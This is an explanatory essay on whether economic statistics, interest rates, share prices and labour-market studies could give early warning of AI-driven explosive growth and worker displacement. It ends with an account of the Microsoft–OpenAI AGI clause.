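Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the theoretical literature and include a model in which the usual statistics give no warning at all. In this model, firms already know how to build a robot that can do any worker's job, but it costs too much. They start building robots once

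K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

where K/L is capital per worker, 1/θ is the cost of a robot that replaces one worker, and α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, a robot becomes worth building when it costs less than twice the capital per worker. In an economy with $200,000 of equipment per worker, the break-even price would be $400,000.

Nobody builds robots until they become profitable. Before then, growth is steady, wages rise with productivity and the labour share stays at two thirds. Afterwards, growth accelerates and the labour share falls towards zero. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rising wages will eventually make robots profitable, "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

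The model does have a leading indicator, which is the gap between capital per worker and the price of a robot equivalent to a worker. Government statisticians do not publish it, but someone who knew the robot's price could see the gap closing. In practice, it would be hard to establish that the robot really was equivalent.

Trammell and Korinek find it much easier to predict growth and the labour share than wages. In almost all the models they review, once capital becomes a good enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself, growth accelerates sharply and the labour share falls towards zero. Wages may rise or fall. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise rapidly even as workers' share of income vanishes, because total income is growing so fast. If robots improve much faster than other technology, firms may move capital out of the equipment that makes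 workers productive, and wages can fall.

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) shows that wages could also fall and then recover. In its model, solving a problem takes two kinds of knowledge, and AI is better than people at one and worse at the other. Firms can have machines attempt problems first and refer the ones they cannot solve to people, or have people go first and refer the hard ones to machines.

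The result depends on whether the helper can only supply a complete solution ("additive" communication) or people and machines can combine partial solutions ("superadditive" communication). In the second case, a machine that can apply tax law and an accountant who knows the client's business might together solve a problem that neither could solve alone.

Ide and Talamàs prove that when AI improves at its stronger skill, labour income does not fall and usually rises. When AI improves at its weaker skill, labour income falls if partial solutions can be combined, and may rise or fall if they cannot. These results apply while AI is worse than people at one of the skills. The table extends their formulas beyond that point, using human skill levels of 0.5 and 0.6 from one of their illustrations and an assumed level of 0.9 for AI's stronger skill.

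| AI's weaker skill (people have 0.6) | Wage if helpers give only complete solutions | Wage if partial solutions can be combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In both columns, the wage falls as machines need less help from people. It rises again once machines mainly advise people, because better advice makes each person more productive. If partial solutions can be combined, the wage does not return to its starting level.

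The recovery assumes that people can always find another problem worth solving and that extra solutions do not lower the price of a solution. In the earlier example, people instead crowd into the few tasks that machines cannot do. Economists who saw wages fall could not tell a temporary dip from a collapse until they found out which description was closer to reality. Ide and Talamàs suggest measuring how well people and AI combine partial solutions in different kinds of work, which researchers could do before wages moved.

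Average wages can also mislead because they cover only people who still have work. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that a person keeps the job as long as at least one core task still needs a human. As machines take over more tasks, fewer jobs meet that condition, so total labour income can shrink while average income in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A country near full automation could therefore report record average pay.

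Edhan and Hellman identify three forces that determine whether labour income collapses. Machines displace people from tasks, they make people more productive in the tasks that remain, and growing stocks of capital and artificial labour change how much each worker's contribution is worth. Adding artificial labour reduces labour income if it is a close enough substitute for people, and raises it otherwise.

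Their main subject is who pays for automation. Automation needs continuing investment, some of which comes from workers' savings, and displacement can reduce those savings. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which the owners of machines can finance further automation from their own income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, the owners receive 40 and save 30 per cent of that, and continued automation costs 14. The owners save only 12, so they need to borrow the other 2 from workers. If further automation cut output to 98 but raised the owners' income to 50, they would save 15 and could finance continued automation themselves, as long as it cost no more than 15.

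Breakaway can therefore happen while output is falling, and it does not by itself mean that labour income will collapse. The balance between owners' savings and the cost of automation is another possible warning sign, but the paper is theoretical and does not estimate how close any economy is to breakaway.

### Nordhaus's six tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) is the most direct attempt to look for a warning in existing data. Nordhaus revised the paper in January 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. The results below come from the 2017 version. For practical purposes, Nordhaus takes an economic singularity to begin when output grows by more than 20 per cent a year.

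He argues that fast computers alone would not bring this about, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace them. If the elasticity of substitution is above one, firms shift towards information capital, such as computers and software, as it improves. Information capital then makes up more of the economy, and because the economy also produces it, growth becomes self-reinforcing. If the elasticity is below one, the slowest-growing input limits growth, and further progress in computing eventually has little effect.

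Nordhaus ran a simulation in which labour was constant, capital became 10 per cent more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution between them was 1.25. Growth appeared to change little for decades, then accelerated sharply after about 70 years. Wages were also rising by 200 per cent a year in year 80, although labour's share of income was shrinking towards zero.

He first tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with fast-falling prices, which would speed up growth without causing a singularity. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending moved slightly in the opposite direction, reducing growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. He then applied six tests to production.

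| Sign of an approaching singularity | Data, United States | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous, since it is close to one | None |
| Productivity growth is rising | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Income shares, 1948–2015 | Weakly positive: up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
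| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Private capital and business output since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly and then levelled off | None |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Weakly positive | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity is surging outside information technology | Industries outside IT, to 2014 | Negative | None |

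The last test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers were improving far more than the statistics showed, the firms using them should have unexplained gains in productivity. Nordhaus found no such gains across the whole economy.

The two positive results are weak. Nordhaus noted that part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors. Information capital's share rose mainly because of intellectual property, while the share of computers and related equipment had recently declined. He concluded that the singularity was not near. He also expected the disappearance of labour's share of income to "flash warning signals", giving people time to adapt.

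The dates deserve less confidence than the readings. Nordhaus's date of 2100 comes from extending capital's share along a straight line to 80 per cent, the level at which growth passes 20 per cent in his simulation. His own theory implies a curve. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital's share to labour's grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, where σ is the elasticity. To go from a capital share of 40 per cent to one of 80, this ratio must rise sixfold. If effective capital per worker grows at a continuous rate g, that takes

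T = ln(6) × σ / ((σ − 1) × g)

With g at 15 per cent a year, the wait is about 250 years if σ is 1.05, 60 years if it is 1.25 and 24 years if it is 2. Nordhaus wrote that on the value of σ "the data speak softly if at all". It is hard to tell from the data whether σ is 1.05 or 1.25, yet the difference moves the date by almost two centuries.

The elasticity could change without warning. In the worked example, an economist who compared years with different amounts of capital but the same degree of automation would measure an elasticity of 0.5 until machines could do ten elevenths of the tasks. Capital and labour would then become perfect substitutes. The test would turn positive only after wages had collapsed.

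*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data that make machines more productive. The data bring diminishing returns but never wear out. Although capital and labour are complements at any given moment, the growing stock of data eventually lets machines replace people within each task, and output becomes infinite in a finite time. This result is theoretical, but it means that a measured elasticity below one does not rule out the kind of growth Nordhaus was looking for.

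Slow growth in the past is also weaker evidence against a future singularity than it may seem. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* concludes that economic extrapolation does not give good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. In a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one contributor accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity but still gave one a meaningful probability. Both positions are reasonable, because Nordhaus tested whether a particular process had begun by about 2015, and data from before today's AI systems could not show what those systems would do.

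*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, turns the tests into a continuing exercise. It starts from Nordhaus's six indicators and follows several at once so that no single one dominates. It uses fixed rules to grade whether each shows evidence of a takeoff and how strong that evidence is, and it records the grades over time, which makes an inconvenient reading harder to explain away later. The lab cautions that all the indicators could point to a takeoff without explosive growth following.

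Productivity growth is the indicator economists now dispute most. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics believed AI was contributing substantially to it. He pointed out that output in America's information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. However, those industries are the heaviest users of AI, and Nordhaus's sixth test is for productivity gains everywhere else.

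*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article republished by The Nightly, reports that the share of working hours involving generative AI rose only from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. If people produced a quarter more during those extra hours, total output would rise by about 0.4 per cent. That would be noticeable in a country whose productivity usually grows by 1 or 2 per cent a year, but it is far below Nordhaus's threshold. Brown could be right about AI's contribution even if the second test shows no sign of a singularity.

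A different signal, the output an economy gets from its capital, might be easier to interpret but slower to appear. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) distinguishes technologies that make capital cheaper for each unit of output from those that make each dollar of new capital more productive. Electrification, automation, computers and the internet did only the first, and firms bought more capital as a result. If AI made new capital more productive by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital. The output from capital would then follow an upward curve not seen in the 75 years of American data since the Second World War. The preprint suggests that annual data could show whether this is happening within about 13 years of AI's large-scale deployment. A government that waited for the answer might therefore act more than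 a decade late.

### Interest rates

Statistics on output and income describe what has already happened. Bond and share prices depend on what investors expect, so they could change earlier.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made the best-known argument of this kind in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, and developed it in a later paper. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. The three argued that people have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in 30 years or if they expect AI to kill everyone. They would save less and borrow more in either case, so long-term interest rates would rise whether investors expected transformative AI to go well or badly.

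A standard formula expresses the argument:

r = ρ + γg + x

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and x is the annual risk of extinction. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3 per cent.

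Suppose investors become certain that growth will jump to 20 per cent in ten years. Growth would then average 14 per cent over 30 years, and the 30-year interest rate should be 15 per cent. Rates have come nowhere near that level. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years, and that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher rates.

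The argument is much weaker against investors who consider such a jump possible but unlikely. If p is the probability of the jump, the 30-year rate in the same example is

r = 1% − (1/30) × ln((1 − p)e^(−0.6) + p·e^(−4.2))

A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate only from 3.0 to 3.3 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance raises it only to 5.2 per cent. A bond pays the same amount whether or not growth becomes explosive, but the money is worth much more to its owner if growth stays ordinary, so that case largely determines the bond's price. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but they do little to show that investors consider it impossible.

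The long horizon also makes it harder to correct a mistaken price. An investor who correctly predicts what will happen in 2045 may lose money for years before other investors agree. Someone who expects extinction has little reason to trade on that belief, because the profit would be of little use to them.

For a functional singularity, even the direction of the effect on interest rates is uncertain. People who expect machines to take over their work have reason to save more, which would push rates down. In the worked example, automation between 70 and 90 per cent raises output by about half but cuts wages by three quarters, so workers would have reason to save more and owners of capital to save less. Trammell and Korinek add that people who live mainly on capital income currently tend to save more than people who live on wages, so a shift of income towards capital could also increase saving.

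Evidence from 2025 does not support the idea that rising interest rates would give a simple warning. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors came to expect less growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or a world without scarcity were less likely. The study covered few releases, and other news affects bonds too, so the result doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. But if each new model had made investors more confident of explosive growth, one would expect yields to have risen.

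A rise in long-term interest rates would not be a clear warning unless economists could rule out other causes. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from below zero in late 2021 to around 2.5 per cent in 2025, but most of the rise came in 2022, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Government borrowing also affects long-term rates, as does the money that technology companies need for data centres.

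### Share prices and investment

Share prices have responded to AI far more visibly. In October 2025 the chip designer Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Investment has risen too. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77 per cent more than the year before. This spending is some evidence of what the companies expect, but a company might invest this much because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it thinks large-scale displacement is a long way off.

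The stock market as a whole is a poor guide to expected growth. In a simple model, the price of shares relative to dividends is 1/(r − g). Faster growth raises dividends, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value them. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 2, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent would cut the price from 33 times dividends to 9 times. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel.

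High share prices for AI companies don't necessarily mean that investors are optimistic either. The economist Andrew Chen argues in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025) that investors may buy AI shares as insurance. If AI destroyed the value of their work and their other investments, AI shares might be among the few assets to gain value. Investors would then pay more for the shares because they feared that outcome, even if they thought it unlikely.

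Comparing companies' market values can reveal more about displacement. In early February 2026, Anthropic released tools that let Claude do routine legal work. Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal databases and software, each lost more than a tenth of their market value in a day. Investors reacted to a threat to one kind of office work long before anyone could know whether law firms would cancel their subscriptions. They may have overreacted, and a fall in a software company's value does not show how many of its customers' tasks will be automated.

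## How soon would statistics show that it had begun?

Unlike share prices, employment and output figures change only after firms have changed how they work, and economists then need more time to tell a real change from noise.

The delay begins inside the firm. A call centre has 100 staff, a fifth of whom leave each year. If it installs software that takes over 30 per cent of their work, dismisses nobody and stops replacing people who leave, it will need about 19 months to get down to 70 staff. The displacement happens in the first week, but the company never reports a layoff. The losers are the people it would otherwise have hired, who are hard to count because they may be unemployed, studying or working elsewhere.

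Statistical agencies then have to collect the figures and correct them. In August 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that it had probably overcounted jobs that March by 818,000, or about 0.5 per cent. It later put the error at about 600,000. No one could have detected the loss of half a per cent of jobs to machines from the uncorrected figures.

Private data arrive sooner but can swing widely. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) compares job postings in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. The gap was 29 per cent in its September edition, down from 40 per cent in July. A burst counts as a trend only if it lasts, so identifying one still takes time.

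### Noise in a monthly survey

Sampling error delays detection by an amount that can be estimated. Suppose a survey measures a group's unemployment rate each month with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to be from the true rate because the survey covers only part of the group. Machines then start raising the true rate by 0.05 points a month.

A comparison of two months contains two such errors, so the difference has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42 points. To be significant at the 95 per cent level, it must exceed 1.96 times that, or 0.83 points. The wait is therefore

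0.83 / 0.05 ≈ 17 months

Even then, an economist has only a 50 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result, because sampling error is as likely to make the measured rise too small as too large. The chance reaches 80 per cent after 24 months.

The assumed standard error of 0.3 points is optimistic for a small group. If 6 per cent of the group are unemployed, a simple random sample needs about 6,300 respondents to achieve it. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 0.75 points and the wait is 42 months.

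Averaging several months shortens the wait. If the economist compares the latest three months with the twelve months before the rise began, the standard error falls to 0.3 × √(1/3 + 1/12), or about 0.19 points, and the wait falls to 9 months. Averaging the latest twelve months reduces the error further, but the wait grows to 11 months because the average includes many months when the rise had barely started. The real gain is usually smaller because neighbouring months share most of their respondents, and so some of their errors. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the source of the US unemployment rate, interviews a household for four months, drops it for eight and then interviews it for four more.

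These waits assume a steady rise, whereas a functional singularity requires exponential growth in displacement. If the extra unemployment starts at 0.05 points and doubles every year, it reaches 0.83 points after

12 × log₂(0.83 / 0.05) ≈ 49 months

A year later it is 1.7 points, and a year after that 3.3. Halving the survey's standard error would halve the time needed to detect a steady rise, but it would shorten the time needed to detect an exponential one by only one doubling time, which is a year in this example.

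Seasonal changes in unemployment can cause false alarms. Jacobs reports in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment* that unemployment among American graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 4.4 per cent in April 2025 to 9.3 per cent in August. Many of them had only just left university, so an analyst has to compare August with earlier Augusts, which means waiting for the same season to return.

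Searching through many groups also creates false alarms. If an economist tests 20 unrelated groups in which nothing has changed, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 95 per cent level. The economist can guard against this by naming the group in advance or by waiting for later data to see whether the result persists.

### Recessions and the Sahm rule

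Economists have long experience of detecting one kind of turning point, the start and end of recessions. In the US, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates them using six main monthly series, including employment, income and industrial production. It considers how deep a decline is, how widely it has spread and how long it has lasted. The dates below come from the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*.

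| Peak before the recession | Committee announced the peak | Delay | Low point of the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 months | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 months | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 months | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months | April 2020 |

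When the committee announced that the recessions of 1990 and 2020 had begun, both had already reached their low points. It took even longer, between 8 and 21 months, to announce the low points. The committee was quickest to announce the start of the 2020 recession, a sudden collapse that could not be mistaken for noise.

The committee deliberately waits until it has no doubt that a turning point has occurred and until agencies have made their standard revisions. The delay makes its dates more likely to last, and it has not changed one since its creation in 1978. A committee looking for a functional singularity would have less data to work with, because no agency publishes a monthly count of workplace functions that machines have taken over.

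The economist Claudia Sahm devised a faster method in 2019. Her rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least 0.5 points above its lowest value in the previous twelve months. Applied to past data, it gives a signal a few months into each recession since 1970.

In July 2024 the rule signalled a recession. Unemployment had averaged 4.13 per cent over the latest three months (4.0, 4.1 and 4.3), which was 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.60. Sahm doubted that a recession had begun. Immigration had enlarged the labour force, and unemployment can rise when people start looking for work faster than firms hire them, even if firms are not cutting jobs. In October 2025 the NBER still listed no business-cycle peak after February 2020.

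The rule had identified a real rise in unemployment, but the rise had a different cause from past ones. This problem would be worse with a similar rule for displacement. Sahm could choose 0.5 points because that threshold fitted known recessions, but there are no past functional singularities to fit a threshold to.

### The productivity slowdown and its reversal

Changes in long-run growth are harder to recognise than recessions. American output per hour grew at nearly 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, at about half that rate until 1995, and then at nearly 3 per cent again for about a decade.

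Nordhaus published *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* in 1972, but economists spent years debating how much of the slowdown was temporary. The oil shock of 1973 and the recession that followed gave them plausible short-term explanations. When Edward Denison published a book on the slowdown in 1979, he still could not explain much of it. The delay contributed to policy mistakes. Athanasios Orphanides later showed that American policymakers in the 1970s had greatly overestimated how much the economy could produce, which led them to keep policy too loose as inflation rose.

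Economists took about five years to recognize the acceleration in productivity growth. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth picked up around 1995, but detailed studies did not begin to credit information technology until about 2000. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration to it, while Robert Gordon argued that much of the improvement outside the manufacture of computers and other durable goods reflected the economic boom.

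A shift in average productivity growth takes years to detect because growth varies from year to year. Suppose this variation is random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and economists know the old average exactly. A change of d points in the average then becomes statistically significant after about (1.96 × 1.5 / d)² years. A change of 1.4 points, roughly the size of those in 1973 and 1995, would take between four and five years, and a change of half a point would take about 35.

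Other data can shorten the wait. James Kahn and Robert Rich of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York built a model in 2006 that also used consumption and pay, since both should follow productivity in the long run. They reported that it could detect a change in trend within a year or two.

Slow adoption can also hide a technology's effect. If a machine eventually raises national productivity by 1 per cent but takes five years to spread, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth during those years.

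Firms may also be making investments that statisticians do not count. The statistics would then understate a new technology's effect on productivity growth at first and overstate it later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units. The firm assigns five of them to redesign its processes around a new machine, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5 per cent, although those five workers are building something valuable. When the redesign is finished, all 100 return to production and make 108 units. Measured productivity then jumps by almost 14 per cent, though the firm is only 8 per cent more productive than at the start.

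Statisticians sometimes correct such omissions, but late. The US government began to count business software as investment only in 1999, and the change raised its estimates of growth in earlier years. Statisticians could later do the same with the money and time that firms now spend reorganising work around AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The ongoing dispute over whether AI has reduced employment tests how quickly economists can detect displacement. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best-known evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by the extent to which language models could do or speed up their tasks.

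Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

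Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, as in the call-centre example, but were not dismissing more of those they already employed.

In a sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers grew 17.9 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth over the 43 months, with a standard error of 3.6 points. If the gap opened steadily and the standard error was about the same throughout, the gap would have become statistically significant after about 17 months, around April 2024. Economists could have detected it more than a year before the first version of the paper appeared in August 2025. They still disagree about its cause.

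The most serious rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer to hire experienced people. The occupations that suit remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77). Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

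In separate analyses, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted that the junior share of new hires would be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When the two were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often insignificant. The timing also favours remote work as the explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring was already falling behind in early 2022, when OpenAI had yet to release ChatGPT.

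Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result using the payroll data. Accounting for remote work reduced their gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler did so mainly by position and work history.

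Rising interest rates could also explain the payroll gap, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. Accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap almost unchanged, at 17.8 points. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not describe office work well.

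Adjusting for education makes more difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9.1 points and its standard error rose to 5.3. With that standard error, a true gap of 9 points would have only about a 40 per cent chance of being significant at the 95 per cent level. It is also unclear whether economists should make this adjustment. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, omitting it exaggerates the effect of AI, but if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in formal education, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

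Employment in exposed occupations had also been changing unusually before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and had occurred by November 2022. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

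The ADP firms may also be unrepresentative of the country. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations in 2024 was only 2.2 points, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 5.5 points. The payroll gap over a comparable period was 13.2 points. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show gaps of more than 20 points, but very different results for education, health and public administration.

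This may be partly because the Census Bureau changed the weights in its 2024 survey after improving its estimates of immigration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the survey's gap more than doubled, to 4.7 points, when they counted respondents without weights. Other government data also suggest that the decline extends beyond ADP's clients. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used records that match employers with their staff. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The records do not include occupations, so Tucker could not tell whether the missing jobs were ones that AI could do.

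### Why other studies find so little

Several studies of the same years found little or no effect, partly because they measured unemployment. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the payroll figures for exposed occupations but does not count as unemployed.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines Current Population Survey data from June, July and August 2026. Fairlie and Wu thought this might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points but did not change that result.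 Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

Their result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' prospects, but weaker evidence against a slow decline. With 1,000 respondents a month, as in the example above, a difference between two summers would have to reach about 1.2 points to be significant. A comparison group can also hide an effect if AI harms that group too. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and infers that AI is probably not responsible. That is reasonable if AI mainly threatens graduates' jobs, but less so if it also replaces receptionists and call-centre staff.

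Anthropic's labour-market study, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, measured exposure partly by what people use Claude for. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the study found no detectable rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. Massenkoff and McCrory found tentative signs of slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations, which fits the payroll data. They noted that their method would detect a recession among office workers that doubled unemployment in the most exposed jobs from 3 to 6 per cent. It could miss a change of a few tenths of a point.

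A difference that small can appear or disappear depending on how exposure is defined. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a 2025 study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag that tried five measures of exposure. Unemployment was no different among more exposed workers on three of the measures, and differed by 0.2 or 0.3 points on the other two.

The Budget Lab at Yale looks at the whole labour market instead. It tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, reasoning that widespread automation would shrink the share of people in the jobs most at risk. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025) reports that 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix had changed at much the same pace as after the arrival of office computers in 1984 and the internet in 1996. The changes had also begun in 2021, before ChatGPT. Computers and the internet eventually changed a great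 deal of work, so a similar pace now does not rule out large changes later.

The series could also miss what the payroll data show. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 held fewer than 100 of every 1,000 jobs, and 57 per cent of those were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, or at most 57 jobs per 1,000. Starting from 57, growth of 10 per cent would have raised the number to 63, whereas a fall of 11 per cent reduced it to 51, a gap of about 12 jobs per 1,000. Spread across hundreds of occupations and partly offset by growth among older workers, this gap would hardly change the national mix of occupations. If three quarters of the young workers affected had found other jobs or gone back to studying, national unemployment would be only about 0.3 percentage points higher. The findings of the Budget Lab and of Brynjolfsson and colleagues can therefore both be right.

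In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided most of the noise by linking surveys of 25,000 workers, who reported whether they used AI chatbots, to official records of their pay and hours. Lambert and Schindler summarise the result as little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The first version of the study ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent, so it was far more precise than most American research. But it compared pay and hours only among people who already had jobs, and the payroll data suggest that the main losers are people whom firms did not hire. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when AI models were much weaker.

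Studies of firms that adopt AI can miss its effects on employment at other firms. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs. It found that the number of entry-level staff at the companies that invested most in AI grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption. AI may have helped these firms to expand, or growing firms may have been readier to buy it. They may also have taken customers from rivals that then hired fewer people, in which case employment could rise at every adopting firm and still fall overall.

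More months of data will reduce the sampling error in all these studies, but will not by themselves separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. To do that, economists need to study jobs that AI could do but people cannot do from home. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks come close to meeting both conditions, according to the classification Brynjolfsson and colleagues used. They found that among jobs unsuited to remote work, young workers' employment still grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. However, few of these jobs are in the most exposed fifth, so the researchers combined the two most exposed fifths for the comparison.

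## What has happened when people tried to declare or act on such a threshold?

Some companies have had to decide in advance what would happen if machines matched people. Microsoft and OpenAI did so in a contract worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic did so in a safety policy. AI companies have also announced that their systems have reached various human levels, usually by their own measurements.

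### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Since the licence did not cover AGI, the two companies needed a way to tell when a system had reached it.

The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, set a different standard. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes its definition, which is essentially the one in OpenAI's charter. A machine slightly better than the typical clerk, driver and accountant might have satisfied the contract without being a world expert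 in anything. Because most paid work is in other fields, a machine that surpassed every living physicist and chemist might still have fallen short.

In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. Three of the six, including Altman, worked for OpenAI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that letting a board decide this was unusual but probably lawful, and that Microsoft's interests could conflict directly with the nonprofit's. Later that month the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI rehired him, and only one of the six kept a seat, although the definition of AGI stayed the same.

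The companies had reportedly also agreed on a financial measure that year. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

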